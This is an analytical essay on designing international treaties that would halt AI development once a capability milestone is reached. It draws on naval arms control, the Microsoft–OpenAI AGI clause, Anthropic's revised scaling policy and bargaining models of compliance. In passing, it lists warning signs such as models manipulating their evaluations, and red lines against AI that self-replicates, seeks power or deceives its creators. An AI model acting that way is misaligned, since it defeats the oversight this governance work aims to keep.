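The United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had walked out of the conference in January, so the three governments had to plan for a rival that might build larger ships in secret. Unlike the trigger for an AI halt, the treaty's trigger released the signatories from limits instead of imposing them.

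The 1936 London naval treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise automatically to 16 if any signatory of the older Washington naval treaty had not agreed to it by 1 April 1937. Japan declined, and the limit rose. Nobody had to find out what guns Japan was making, because the rule depended on whether Japan had agreed by the deadline.

Under the escalator clause, if a state outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a battleship above the limits, each signatory could judge for itself whether its security required a bigger ship too. It had to tell the others what it planned and why, but after three months of consultation it could go ahead even if they still objected.

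This clause did depend on what Japan was building. On 5 February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to assure them by 20 February that it was not building beyond the limits, and said they would otherwise have to assume it was. Japan refused, objecting that nobody could logically infer a plan to build larger ships from its failure to answer. The three governments invoked the clause anyway, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons.

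Their inference was correct. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* the previous November, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons. But they could not infer the ship's size from Japan's silence, so the new limit was still far below its displacement.

A wrong guess about Japan would only have led the three governments to permit themselves larger ships than they needed. Under an AI halt, a wrong guess would stop a state that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a state whose model had crossed the threshold would refuse inspectors 80 percent of the time, and a state with nothing to report would refuse 40 percent of the time, to protect commercial and military secrets. An outsider who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the threshold had been crossed should then raise that estimate only to 67 percent after a refusal.

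If the treaty specifies in advance that refusing inspection counts as crossing the threshold, however, a state below it has a strong reason to let the inspectors in. Most of the remaining refusals would then come from states with something to hide. The rule also burdens innocent states, because their rivals can demand access to secrets under threat of a halt. Inspectors employed by neither state would reduce this problem.

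### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI have signed something close to a milestone bet on AI. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and received rights to its technology until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). OpenAI's board decided whether this had happened, although OpenAI stood to gain if it had.

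Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Microsoft was in the position of a state that expects the milestone to come late.

When Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the companies added a test for "sufficient AGI" to their agreement, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board found that its systems could generate the maximum profits due to investors. Microsoft's share of that maximum was $92 billion at the time.

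This number made the test look more objective than it was. The systems only had to be capable of earning the money, so the board would have been relying on a forecast. OpenAI still made the finding, but Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation and could now obstruct the finding by objecting to the method.

By 2025 the two companies were openly at odds. Altman suggested that AGI was in sight, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such talk as hype and proposed economic growth of 10 percent a year as the test. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause, and OpenAI needed its approval to restructure. The negotiators also discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a higher threshold.

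Under the agreement OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would then verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). The panel could reject a declaration but could not make one. Microsoft could not ask the panel for a ruling either, though it had no reason to, since it stood to lose if the panel confirmed AGI.

The companies also reduced what Microsoft would lose if the panel verified AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Verification would end its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but that access would expire in 2030 anyway. Verification would also end OpenAI's duty to share revenue with Microsoft, so OpenAI still had a reason to declare AGI.

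In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Two months later, the companies dropped both. Microsoft announced an amended deal under which OpenAI pays a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel.

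*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. OpenAI had never formally declared AGI, so the panel had no declaration to verify.

Over seven years the two companies tried three ways of deciding whether AGI had arrived, then replaced the milestone with dates and a cap on payments. This does not show that an expert panel would have failed, and OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers may have mattered more in the negotiations than the clause. Companies can drop a disputed milestone easily because they can compensate each other with money and shares. Two states that wanted to do the same would have to find something else to trade. A state that expected the milestone soon might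 get nothing in return, since its rival could refuse to recognise that the trigger had been met.

### Judges for an AI trigger

Researchers have proposed safety institutes, panels of scientists and joint inspectors as judges for AI agreements. Most of these proposals concern rules that take effect immediately, but a milestone-triggered agreement could use the same bodies.

Scholefield and colleagues would give an international network of government AI safety institutes the authority to pause development above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. But a government institute will probably judge much as its government does. If the American and Chinese institutes had to agree, the network would miss most cases in which the trigger had been met, just as the two governments would.

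An institute from a third country could settle a disagreement if both states trusted it. The institutes that Scholefield and colleagues listed in early 2025 were in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A Chinese government would probably see several of these as belonging to American allies. Singapore's would be the easiest to accept, but it would need enough staff and computing power to test the strongest models in both countries, and both governments would have to allow the tests.

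In MacAskill's plan for a pause, a panel of leading experts would decide whether AI progress had crossed the agreed point, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data only as guidelines. A panel has an advantage over an automatic rule because it can disregard a benchmark that models have merely learned to pass. A reader's comment under Forethought's note warned that a benchmark could signal an "intelligence explosion" when none was happening.

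The plan doesn't specify who would appoint the panel or how many members must agree. MacAskill expected that the United States would probably still be "calling the shots". That might be tolerable for a one-month pause, but China would not stake its whole AI programme on a panel that Washington had chosen. Neutral experts are also scarce, because many of the people best able to judge an advanced model work for the companies that build such models or depend on those companies for access.

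MIRI's draft treaty puts the United States and China on an Executive Council that acts by unanimous consensus. Inspectors from both countries must approve a large training run, so either state can stop one. But the Council also arbitrates disputes, and a state accused of a violation votes on whether to confirm it, so that state can block the finding. Either member can also block the short-notice inspections that might supply the evidence.

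If the Council had to agree that the trigger had been met, it would recognize few of the milestones that were reached. Its inspectors could identify more if the treaty required both of them to certify every three months that no model had passed the test. But a missing signature would then start the halt, so either government could start it by telling its inspector not to sign.

A compromise between these designs would let either state declare a crossing, which would stop all large training runs for 30 days while a panel examined the models. The halt would continue only if the panel confirmed the crossing. With the probabilities used above, a lasting halt would follow 75 percent of real crossings and 3 percent of cases without a crossing.

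If a halt for the remaining four years of a treaty costs the losing state 100, a month's halt costs it about 2. Payments from about 18 to 36 would then suit both states, a much wider range than the 44 to 45 available when either state can start a permanent halt. The gaining state could abuse the one-month halt by making a new claim every month, so the treaty would have to limit it to perhaps one unconfirmed claim a year. The treaty would also have to specify whether a state that had suspended its own obligations could still make a claim, a question Resolution 2231 left open.

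The panel might also fail to decide within the 30 days. If training then resumed automatically, the accused state could end the halt by withholding its strongest model, and if the halt continued automatically, the accusing state could prolong it by keeping its appointees away. The drafters could instead make the outcome depend on who caused the delay, so that the halt continues if the accused state withheld a model and ends if the accusing state's appointees did not attend. The panel would then have to rule on who was to blame, but it is much easier to establish whether a government handed over a model than what the model can do.

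## Whether the state that loses the bet will comply

Even if a panel confirms within 30 days that a model has crossed the threshold, the accused government may keep training. No court can force a great power to stop. Whether it stops depends on how it has prepared since signing and on what it would then lose by halting or by refusing to halt.

### Rushing before the halt

A halt freezes the advantages each state has on the day it starts, so a government that expects one has good reason to finish its largest training runs first. If the largest runs are growing fivefold a year and one state brings forward six months of growth, its strongest model at the freeze will have about 2.2 times the training compute it would otherwise have had. If the rival does the same, both have spent the money and neither has gained an advantage over the other. American weapons designers rushed in this way when they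 tested large warheads before the 150-kiloton limit took effect.

The state that expects the milestone early thinks it has perhaps two years, so it will probably start rushing at once. The state that expects it late sees no hurry and may start only when the evidence changes its mind, by which time its rival will have a long head start. The state that expects the milestone late should therefore ask for a higher payment.

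The indicator that triggers the halt affects which reserves a state builds up. If the trigger is a test result, a state that fears the halt has little reason to train stronger models, because that brings the halt closer. It can instead build data centres, stockpile chips and keep new algorithms to itself, none of which shows up in a test. These reserves also make it more tempting to break the promise later, because the state could then move faster.

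Drafters could make rushing less rewarding by having the halt also ban the use of large models trained after signing, but states would then give up more by obeying the halt. Drafters could instead limit how fast each state adds chips, starting on the day of signing, but the state that expects the milestone later signed a milestone treaty to avoid immediate restrictions.

### Leaving in time

Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw after giving notice, often six months in advance. The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which barred a national missile defence, and its withdrawal took effect in June 2002. A milestone treaty with a similar clause would bind a state to halt only if the state failed to foresee the milestone early enough to withdraw first.

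Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 400 hours. The best models are at about 40 hours and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so the trigger is about a year away. The late-expecting state can see this too. If it gives six months' notice now, it will be out of the agreement six months before the halt, and it can keep the 34 it was paid for signing.

If four out of five triggers came with this much warning, and the losing state always used it to withdraw, the halt would take effect only one time in five. The state that expects the milestone early should then pay at most about 10 for the promise instead of 48, and its rival should accept as little as 4 instead of 20. If the first state overlooked the exit clause and paid 34, it would lose about 24 on average, even if its forecast of the technology was right.

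Leaving also harms the state, because other governments will trust it less. If that harm is 30, the state should leave once it puts the chance of the trigger above 30 percent. A state that began at 20 percent reaches 30 percent after seeing evidence that is only about 1.7 times as likely if the trigger will occur as if it won't.

A longer notice period would help. With two years' notice, the losing state would have to foresee the trigger when the horizon was about a hundredth of the threshold, and forecasts that far ahead are poor. The treaty could also bar withdrawal once the indicator passed a lower warning level, or keep the halt binding for three years on any state that left. These clauses turn a lawful departure into a breach, so they work only if the state has a reason not to breach the treaty.

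### Why the promise is hardest to keep when it falls due

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) includes a model of two states that understand each other perfectly and still cannot keep a bargain. One is about to grow stronger and would like to promise not to exploit its new strength, because its rival might otherwise attack now. But both states know that nobody can enforce the promise later.

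In the model, the declining state attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *C*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war today, *p*₂ is its chance from next year on, *C* is the declining state's cost of fighting, and δ is how much a year's benefits are worth today if they come a year later. Suppose δ is 0.9, the rising state's chance today is 50 percent, and a war would cost the declining state as much as three years' control of everything in dispute. It will attack if its rival's chance is about to pass 59 percent. Fearon stresses that the declining state is not afraid of being attacked later. It fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

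Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found the same mechanism in three situations: preventive wars, attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. Each can end in war when power shifts far and fast. A temporarily weak state has to buy off a stronger rival by promising it a share of later gains, but after such a shift, Powell writes, the state that was weak is "certain to want to renege".

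A milestone treaty has this problem. Whichever state is about to build the dangerous model is the rising one, and it has promised not to take the step that would make it stronger. It has to keep that promise once the step is within reach. It received its benefits from the treaty years earlier, when its leaders thought they would probably never have to stop. They can now see that the capability is real, and they may expect their rival to cheat.

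The state that expected the milestone early may also be tempted to break the agreement. It bargained for the halt because it feared the capability, but if its own laboratory reaches the milestone first, a new government may prefer to keep the lead.

Governments often keep agreements because they will need each other again. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to show when this fails. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because he would already be dead. Leaders who think advanced AI would give them a permanent advantage over their rival are in a similar position.

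A long future can also make the treaty harder to negotiate. In a 1998 article, Fearon argued that agreements are easier to enforce between states that expect to deal with each other for decades, but that these states also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will apply for longer.

### What it would take to make the state comply

Let *c* be what the halt costs the losing state, and π the chance that its rival catches it if it secretly carries on. Let *K* be the value of whatever the state has put up as a pledge, and *V* the value of future cooperation that it would lose if caught. The state complies if

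*c* ≤ π(*K* + *V*)

In the one-sided bet, *c* is 100. If π is 0.6 and *V* is 90, the right-hand side is 54 without a pledge, so the state breaks its promise. It complies if the pledge is worth at least about 77.

| Situation | *c* | π | *V* | Pledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0.6 | 90 | 77 |
| Inspectors catch nine cheats in ten | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 21 |
| The halt costs half as much again as expected | 150 | 0.6 | 90 | 160 |
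| The state will need little cooperation afterwards | 100 | 0.6 | 20 | 147 |
| The halt lasts only six months of a possible four years | 12.5 | 0.6 | 90 | None |

The pledge has to be more than twice the payment of 34 the state received for signing. The gap between pledge and payment is wider when the state signed because it thought the trigger very unlikely. The state that staked 680 for a payment of 34 would need a pledge of about 1,040 to comply.

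The condition also affects how much a state must be offered to sign. A state that plans to obey will not sign for less than 20. One that plans to cheat, and has pledged nothing, expects to lose only 54 if the trigger fires, so at a 20 percent chance it will sign for about 11. A state that expects the milestone early and picks the partner asking for the least is therefore likely to choose one that plans to cheat.

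The formula assumes that a state that cheats keeps what it gained even after its rival finds out. That is realistic if inspectors discover a finished model. If they discover an unfinished training run and can get it stopped, the state gains only when it escapes detection, and it complies if (1 − π)*c* ≤ π(*K* + *V*). With the same numbers, the left-hand side is 40 and the right-hand side is 54, so the state complies without any pledge. The speed of detection can therefore matter as much as its probability.

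### Remedies and their limits

A pledge is useful only if the state cannot get it back by force or threat, so a third party has to hold it. Money is the simplest pledge. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so assets held abroad can serve as a kind of pledge. But holding reserves abroad did not stop Russia from invading, and other governments now have a reason to keep less money where a rival can reach it. The holder may also be tempted to declare a breach to keep the pledge, so the best pledge is something its owner values highly and the holder cannot use.

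Losing access to chips in a neutral country's data centres would punish a state, as losing money would, but it would also leave the state with less computing power to train a forbidden model. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain from giving up some sources of its new strength, because that makes a rival less likely to attack. European powers once followed a similar practice called "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains. The neutral country would need to be able to refuse a great power that demanded its chips back, and few countries could.

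Inspection raises π, and it works best if it starts years before the trigger. Inspectors who have counted a country's chips since signing will notice when some go missing. A government is also more willing to let inspectors in while it still thinks the milestone is far off. If it expels them later, it warns its rival before it has built anything. But starting early means the late-expecting state has to bear more years of monitoring.

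A short first pause lowers *c*. If a state steadily loses about 2 a month by pausing and would lose 54 on average by cheating, it will obey a pause of up to about 26 months without a pledge. A treaty could have the model examined during the pause and let the states decide together whether to go on. But the state that loses from the halt can refuse to extend it, in which case the early-expecting state has gained only a delay. The monthly loss may also not be steady. If the leader is weeks away from a decisive capability, the first month could bring the largest loss.

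Penalties deter only if the losing state expects its rival to impose them. Trade restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them, and after a breach the state that expected the milestone early may prefer to save what is left of the relationship. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions that would have punished Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting a fragile trade truce. If the losing state expects a penalty to be imposed only half the time, the penalty has to be twice as large to deter it, about 153 instead of 77.

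A treaty could make penalties automatic, as the snapback of sanctions on Iran did, so that they take effect unless a government acts to prevent them. Governments would then not have to decide to impose penalties when that decision is hardest, but a later government could still order its customs officers to ignore the treaty.

### The threat of restricting trade

A state could also use trade to get a rival to sign. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten to restrict, or "throttle", trade to bring about a mutual deal.

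In the one-sided bet, such a threat would replace some or all of the payment. The late-expecting state expects to lose 20 by signing. If refusing would cost it 15 in lost trade, it will sign for a payment of 5, and if refusing would cost it more than 20, it will sign without any payment.

The same threat could discourage a breach later, but it would probably weaken over time. A state that signed under pressure has a strong reason to find other suppliers and customers before the trigger fires. If a penalty of 77 at signing shrinks by 15 percent each year, it falls to about 34 after five years, and inspectors would have to catch 81 percent of cheats instead of 60 percent to make up the difference. China can also restrict trade. In 2025 the two countries rapidly escalated restrictions on each other and then negotiated to roll them back, so a threat from either would have to remain credible despite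 possible retaliation by the other.

The threat is more convincing for a halt that both states would want if the danger were real. Much of the resistance to such a halt comes from the fear of being left behind, and a state pushed into a mutual halt gets something it values in return, because its rival halts too. In a pure bet, the threat only moves the loss from one side to the other, and the loser still wants to escape.

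### Leaving some terms for later

Some breaches may come from terms that no longer make sense, because drafters who have never seen advanced AI cannot describe everything it will change. Contract lawyers can deal with this by giving one party an option to use later, writing a duty as a general standard instead of a precise rule, requiring the parties to renegotiate after a named event, or sending disputes to an arbitrator. Courts may also release a party when events have made a contract pointless, as when wartime lighting restrictions prevent a customer from lighting a rented neon sign.

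With most of these tools, the parties agree now to be bound by a decision made later with better information. They can also limit that decision in advance. For example, a milestone treaty might let a commission set the compute threshold above which training runs are banned once the trigger fires, but require it to fall between a tenth of the compute used to train the model that set off the trigger and the full amount. The losing state could not then complain that it was bound by an outdated number.

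If the new technology makes one party much stronger, that party will have the most influence over how flexible terms are filled in, and the others may wish they had a fixed text. So flexibility suits the technical details better than the duty to stop.

The losing state might also argue that circumstances have changed so much that the treaty no longer binds it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which the United States has signed but not ratified, allows this argument only within narrow limits, including that the parties did not foresee the change. A milestone treaty names the change in its text, so the argument would be very weak. A government could still use it to defend noncompliance in public.

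### The seabed deadline that passed

States have faced a similar test under a deep-sea mining rule. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor outside national waters. Under a 1994 agreement, a member state whose company wants to mine can ask the Authority's Council to finish its regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must "consider and provisionally approve" a mining application without the finished regulations.

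The Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked the rule in June 2021. The deadline of 9 July 2023 passed without regulations. Nobody could dispute the date, so members argued about what the rule required, including whether the Council could reject an application. The Council set a new target of 2025 and missed that too.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered American officials to speed up seabed mining permits. Days later, a subsidiary of The Metals Company bypassed the International Seabed Authority, which the United States has never joined, and applied to the United States under a 1980 American law. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration shortened the procedure by letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights together.

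The two-year rule had a clear trigger and an automatic consequence, but the states that wanted more time lost almost nothing by missing the deadline. The consequence mattered only if a company applied, and a company has good reason to hesitate before investing in a mine with a disputed, provisional permit. In terms of the compliance condition, the delaying states had no pledge to lose. The case differs considerably from an AI halt, because the rule required an international body to finish its work, not a rival power to stop its own. The rule also seems to have sped up the negotiations, though it did not complete them.

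### What became of the company pledges

AI companies' if-then commitments are the closest evidence from AI itself, and Anthropic's is the best documented. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) traces how the exceptions to the company's pledge to pause grew broader. The first version, in September 2023, mentioned loosening the restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to act.

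Anthropic never used this clause. Instead, it replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists some safeguards that Anthropic will maintain whatever others do, and moves the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

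Anthropic's main reason was that a company that paused alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. Anthropic (2026) also wrote that tests had left some models in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show whether the risk was low or high. It added that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the strictest security standard without help from the state.

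Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the rewrite. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains that declaring a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown, which he thought would badly damage the company for little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities in question, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Government scientists asked to declare a milestone that would stop a national programme would face greater pressure, which is a further reason to use outside judges.

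The timing fits the problem of exit notice. Anthropic replaced its old policy before the trigger fired, and the new version took effect the day it was announced, with no notice period. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the matching security requirements in that time without a pause that might last years. Karnofsky denied that rising danger had prompted the change, said that the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, and thought that waiting until the last moment would send a worse signal to other companies.

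Critics replied that other people had relied on the promise. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He argued that a company has not committed itself if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Critics also quoted an earlier defence of the policy by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger answered that he had said only that the conditions for a pause were clear, not that they would never change. Karnofsky said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what and who had relied on it.

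The two sides partly agreed. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), welcomed the honesty but argued that the change would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another's promises. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an open change to a promise it would not keep. They worried, though, that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

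Everyone could see the change, so the probability of detection, π, was effectively 1. Anthropic had put up no pledge, so only its reputation was at stake, and it judged that a pause would be worse than the damage to its reputation. Critics can reasonably say that it underrated the damage to trust. But an organization will usually break a promise backed only by its reputation when keeping it would be this damaging, and so would a state.

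One part of the new policy is more encouraging for a treaty. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can. It also promises to delay if it is clearly ahead and cannot make such a case, for as long as its lead lasts. A treaty that stopped both sides, with inspectors to confirm it, would supply the assurance that Anthropic said it lacked.

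Assurance that the other side is complying helps most when both states want the halt and each fears only that the other will cheat. A state that has lost a one-sided bet does not want the halt even if its rival obeys, so this assurance would not weaken its main reason for breaking the promise.

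## What current proposals specify, and the case for restricting now or waiting

The conditional proposals published so far all assume that both states would want to stop, or at least slow down, once the danger was close. None involves paying a government to accept a halt it would rather avoid, so the one-sided bet remains theoretical. Two governments could not sign any of these proposals as written, because each leaves the threshold for someone else to choose.

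### Four proposals with a trigger

The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in 2024. Its signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training on their territory once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would set that threshold. A developer could keep building general-purpose models if it showed a regulator that the yearly chance of losing control was below roughly 0.002 percent, which the Observatory gave as the accepted standard for nuclear reactors.

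No developer could show this from experience. To be 95 percent sure that the yearly risk was so low, it would need about 150,000 accident-free years of operation, added up over many models. Regulators would have to judge an argument instead, and a strict regulator could reject every argument and so start the halt on the first day.

Scholefield and colleagues turned the idea into a list of terms in 2025. Institutes would repeatedly audit any model above a compute threshold during its development, and the state would pause any model they judged an unacceptable risk. This restriction is narrower than the 2024 version, which would have stopped unsafe training in every signatory state. Because it stops only one model, the leading state would probably have to pause first while its rival carried on with weaker models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would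 need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone.

The follower's model might then face a more lenient audit. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may get deep access only to models built in their own country, so each institute would have to accept the others' findings. China had no official national institute at the time, though researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work.

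MacAskill's plan begins with the United States committing in advance to a one-month pause at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI speeds up technological progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. During that month, it would hold a convention on topics including further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights.

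MacAskill wants the pause to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and before one country is so far ahead that its rivals' threats no longer matter. He also wants it late enough for political leaders to see that the intelligence explosion is near, and for AI to help with the drafting. Such a moment may not exist. If progress is very fast, the evidence that convinces leaders may arrive after one country has pulled ahead. MacAskill accepts that the plan suits an explosion lasting some months or a few years, and would come too late for one lasting days or weeks.

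Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, advises the two governments to negotiate when to brake, and to leave aside how fast AI should move. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who formerly chaired Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, lists five possible warning signs:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without help
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations
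- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of compute
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

Specified development steps would slow or pause when the agreed signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Judging this would require measuring both capabilities and safeguards, and safeguards measurement is less developed. An advantage of this design is that a state can avoid the restrictions by improving its safeguards, as its rival wants, whereas with most other indicators its easiest course is to hide something.

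Scientists from both countries also agreed on red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in 2024. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises these as a ban on AI that can replicate, improve itself, seek power or deceive its creators, or that enables people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice that September, the scientists signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which added "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Above these thresholds, states could require independent experts to approve a developer's safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, before any further training or release.

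The scientists went furthest towards a shared trigger in London in April 2026. In their joint statement, which appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they asked governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for cyberattack ability. A model that crossed one would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. The scientists wanted these rules in a "legal compact" because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. The rules would restrict only release, so a laboratory could keep training a model that had crossed a threshold.

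| | Scholefield and colleagues | MacAskill | Wagman | IDAIS in London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Training compute, then audits of each model | Benchmarks, investment and economic data, as guidelines | Five warning signs | Ability to mount cyberattacks |
| Threshold | For the institutes to set | For the expert panel to judge | For the two governments to agree | For governments and developers to set |
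| Judge | Safety institutes | Panel of experts | Evaluators inside companies could supply part of the evidence | Evaluators in each country |
| Restriction | Pause of the model that fails | One-month American pause, which others may join | Specified development steps slow or pause | Testing and delayed release |
| Exit | None given | After a month, unless the convention runs longer | Implied: when safeguards catch up | After testing and repairs |

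Leaving the threshold to be decided later makes an agreement easier to draft but riskier to sign. In the earlier example of a halt that both states want, the state that expects the capability later would reject the deal if the chance of a false alarm when the capability does not exist were above about 42 percent. It cannot tell whether the chance is that high until someone has chosen the threshold. If its rival's institute helps choose it, the state will assume the chance is too high.

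### Whether the authors rely on different timelines

None of the four groups uses states' disagreement about when the danger will come as a reason for them to sign. The Existential Risk Observatory argued from uncertainty. It accepted that many people would not support an immediate pause while the missing pieces might still be years away, but warned that one breakthrough might bring human-level AI within a few months of training, so the rules had to exist beforehand. It argued that the treaty would impose almost no burden until such a breakthrough, since all existing AI was far below the line. Someone who doubts that the danger is near could accept the treaty for that reason, but the Observatory did not present it as a bargain between doubters and believers.

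MacAskill's argument relied on forecasts converging. He expected signs of an intelligence explosion to become clearer as it approached, so that many more leaders would support preparing for it. A reader raised the point about states making promises that require little sacrifice. Wagman's argument relied on a shared interest, since neither government gains from losing control of AI or from a catastrophic biological or cyber attack.

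The scientists in Venice came closest to the timeline argument. They wrote that experts expect AI to match human intelligence within decades, and that many expect it imminently, but they asked states to agree on preparations "regardless of their development timescale". That makes the forecasts irrelevant to whether a state should sign, and Karnofsky claimed the same of if-then commitments.

A deal that rests on a shared fear easily passes the no-betting test, but it gives nothing to a government that thinks the danger will never come. In the earlier calculation, a state that put the chance of the danger below 10 percent did better by staying out, because joining meant helping to pay for monitoring. Scholefield and colleagues discuss inducements and consider sharing AI's benefits and setting trade rules the most promising. In one scheme they review, states that met the agreed standards would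 restrict trade in AI products with states that did not. A sceptical government might then sign for access to the market.

### Ending a halt

Drafters have said much less about how a restriction ends than about how it starts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) addresses this with a model in which the NATO countries and China cap training compute and raise the cap once they meet a certain condition. Some states outside the agreement can also develop advanced AI, though less capably, so the members cannot wait indefinitely.

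A halt that ends when scientists solve the safety problems is a milestone agreement in reverse, and it gives states a second event to disagree about. Suppose a state loses about 25 a year under a halt. A government that expects scientists to solve the problems in one year will expect to lose 25, and one that expects them to take four years will expect to lose 100. A drafter could win over a reluctant state with a release condition that the state thinks will be easy to meet. The dispute would then come later, when one state declared the condition met and the other denied it.

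The MIRI draft would not settle such a dispute. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving AI safety problems, experts agree that the methods work, and controls on misuse and a single monitored development project are in place. They give no numerical threshold for any of these conditions. Because the draft's Executive Council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in force by withholding its agreement, and a state that was behind might have good reason to do so.

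### Amodei's pacing essays

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face and feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

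His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent such an agreement. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

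In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he restated the last step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety while keeping American export controls on chips. He also welcomed the new channel for reporting AI incidents. Under this plan, China would accept checks on its laboratories while remaining short of chips, which it would value highly in exchange. The offer could still appeal to Chinese leaders who fear losing control of AI, but it does little to answer Goldstein and Salib's objection that China will refuse a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

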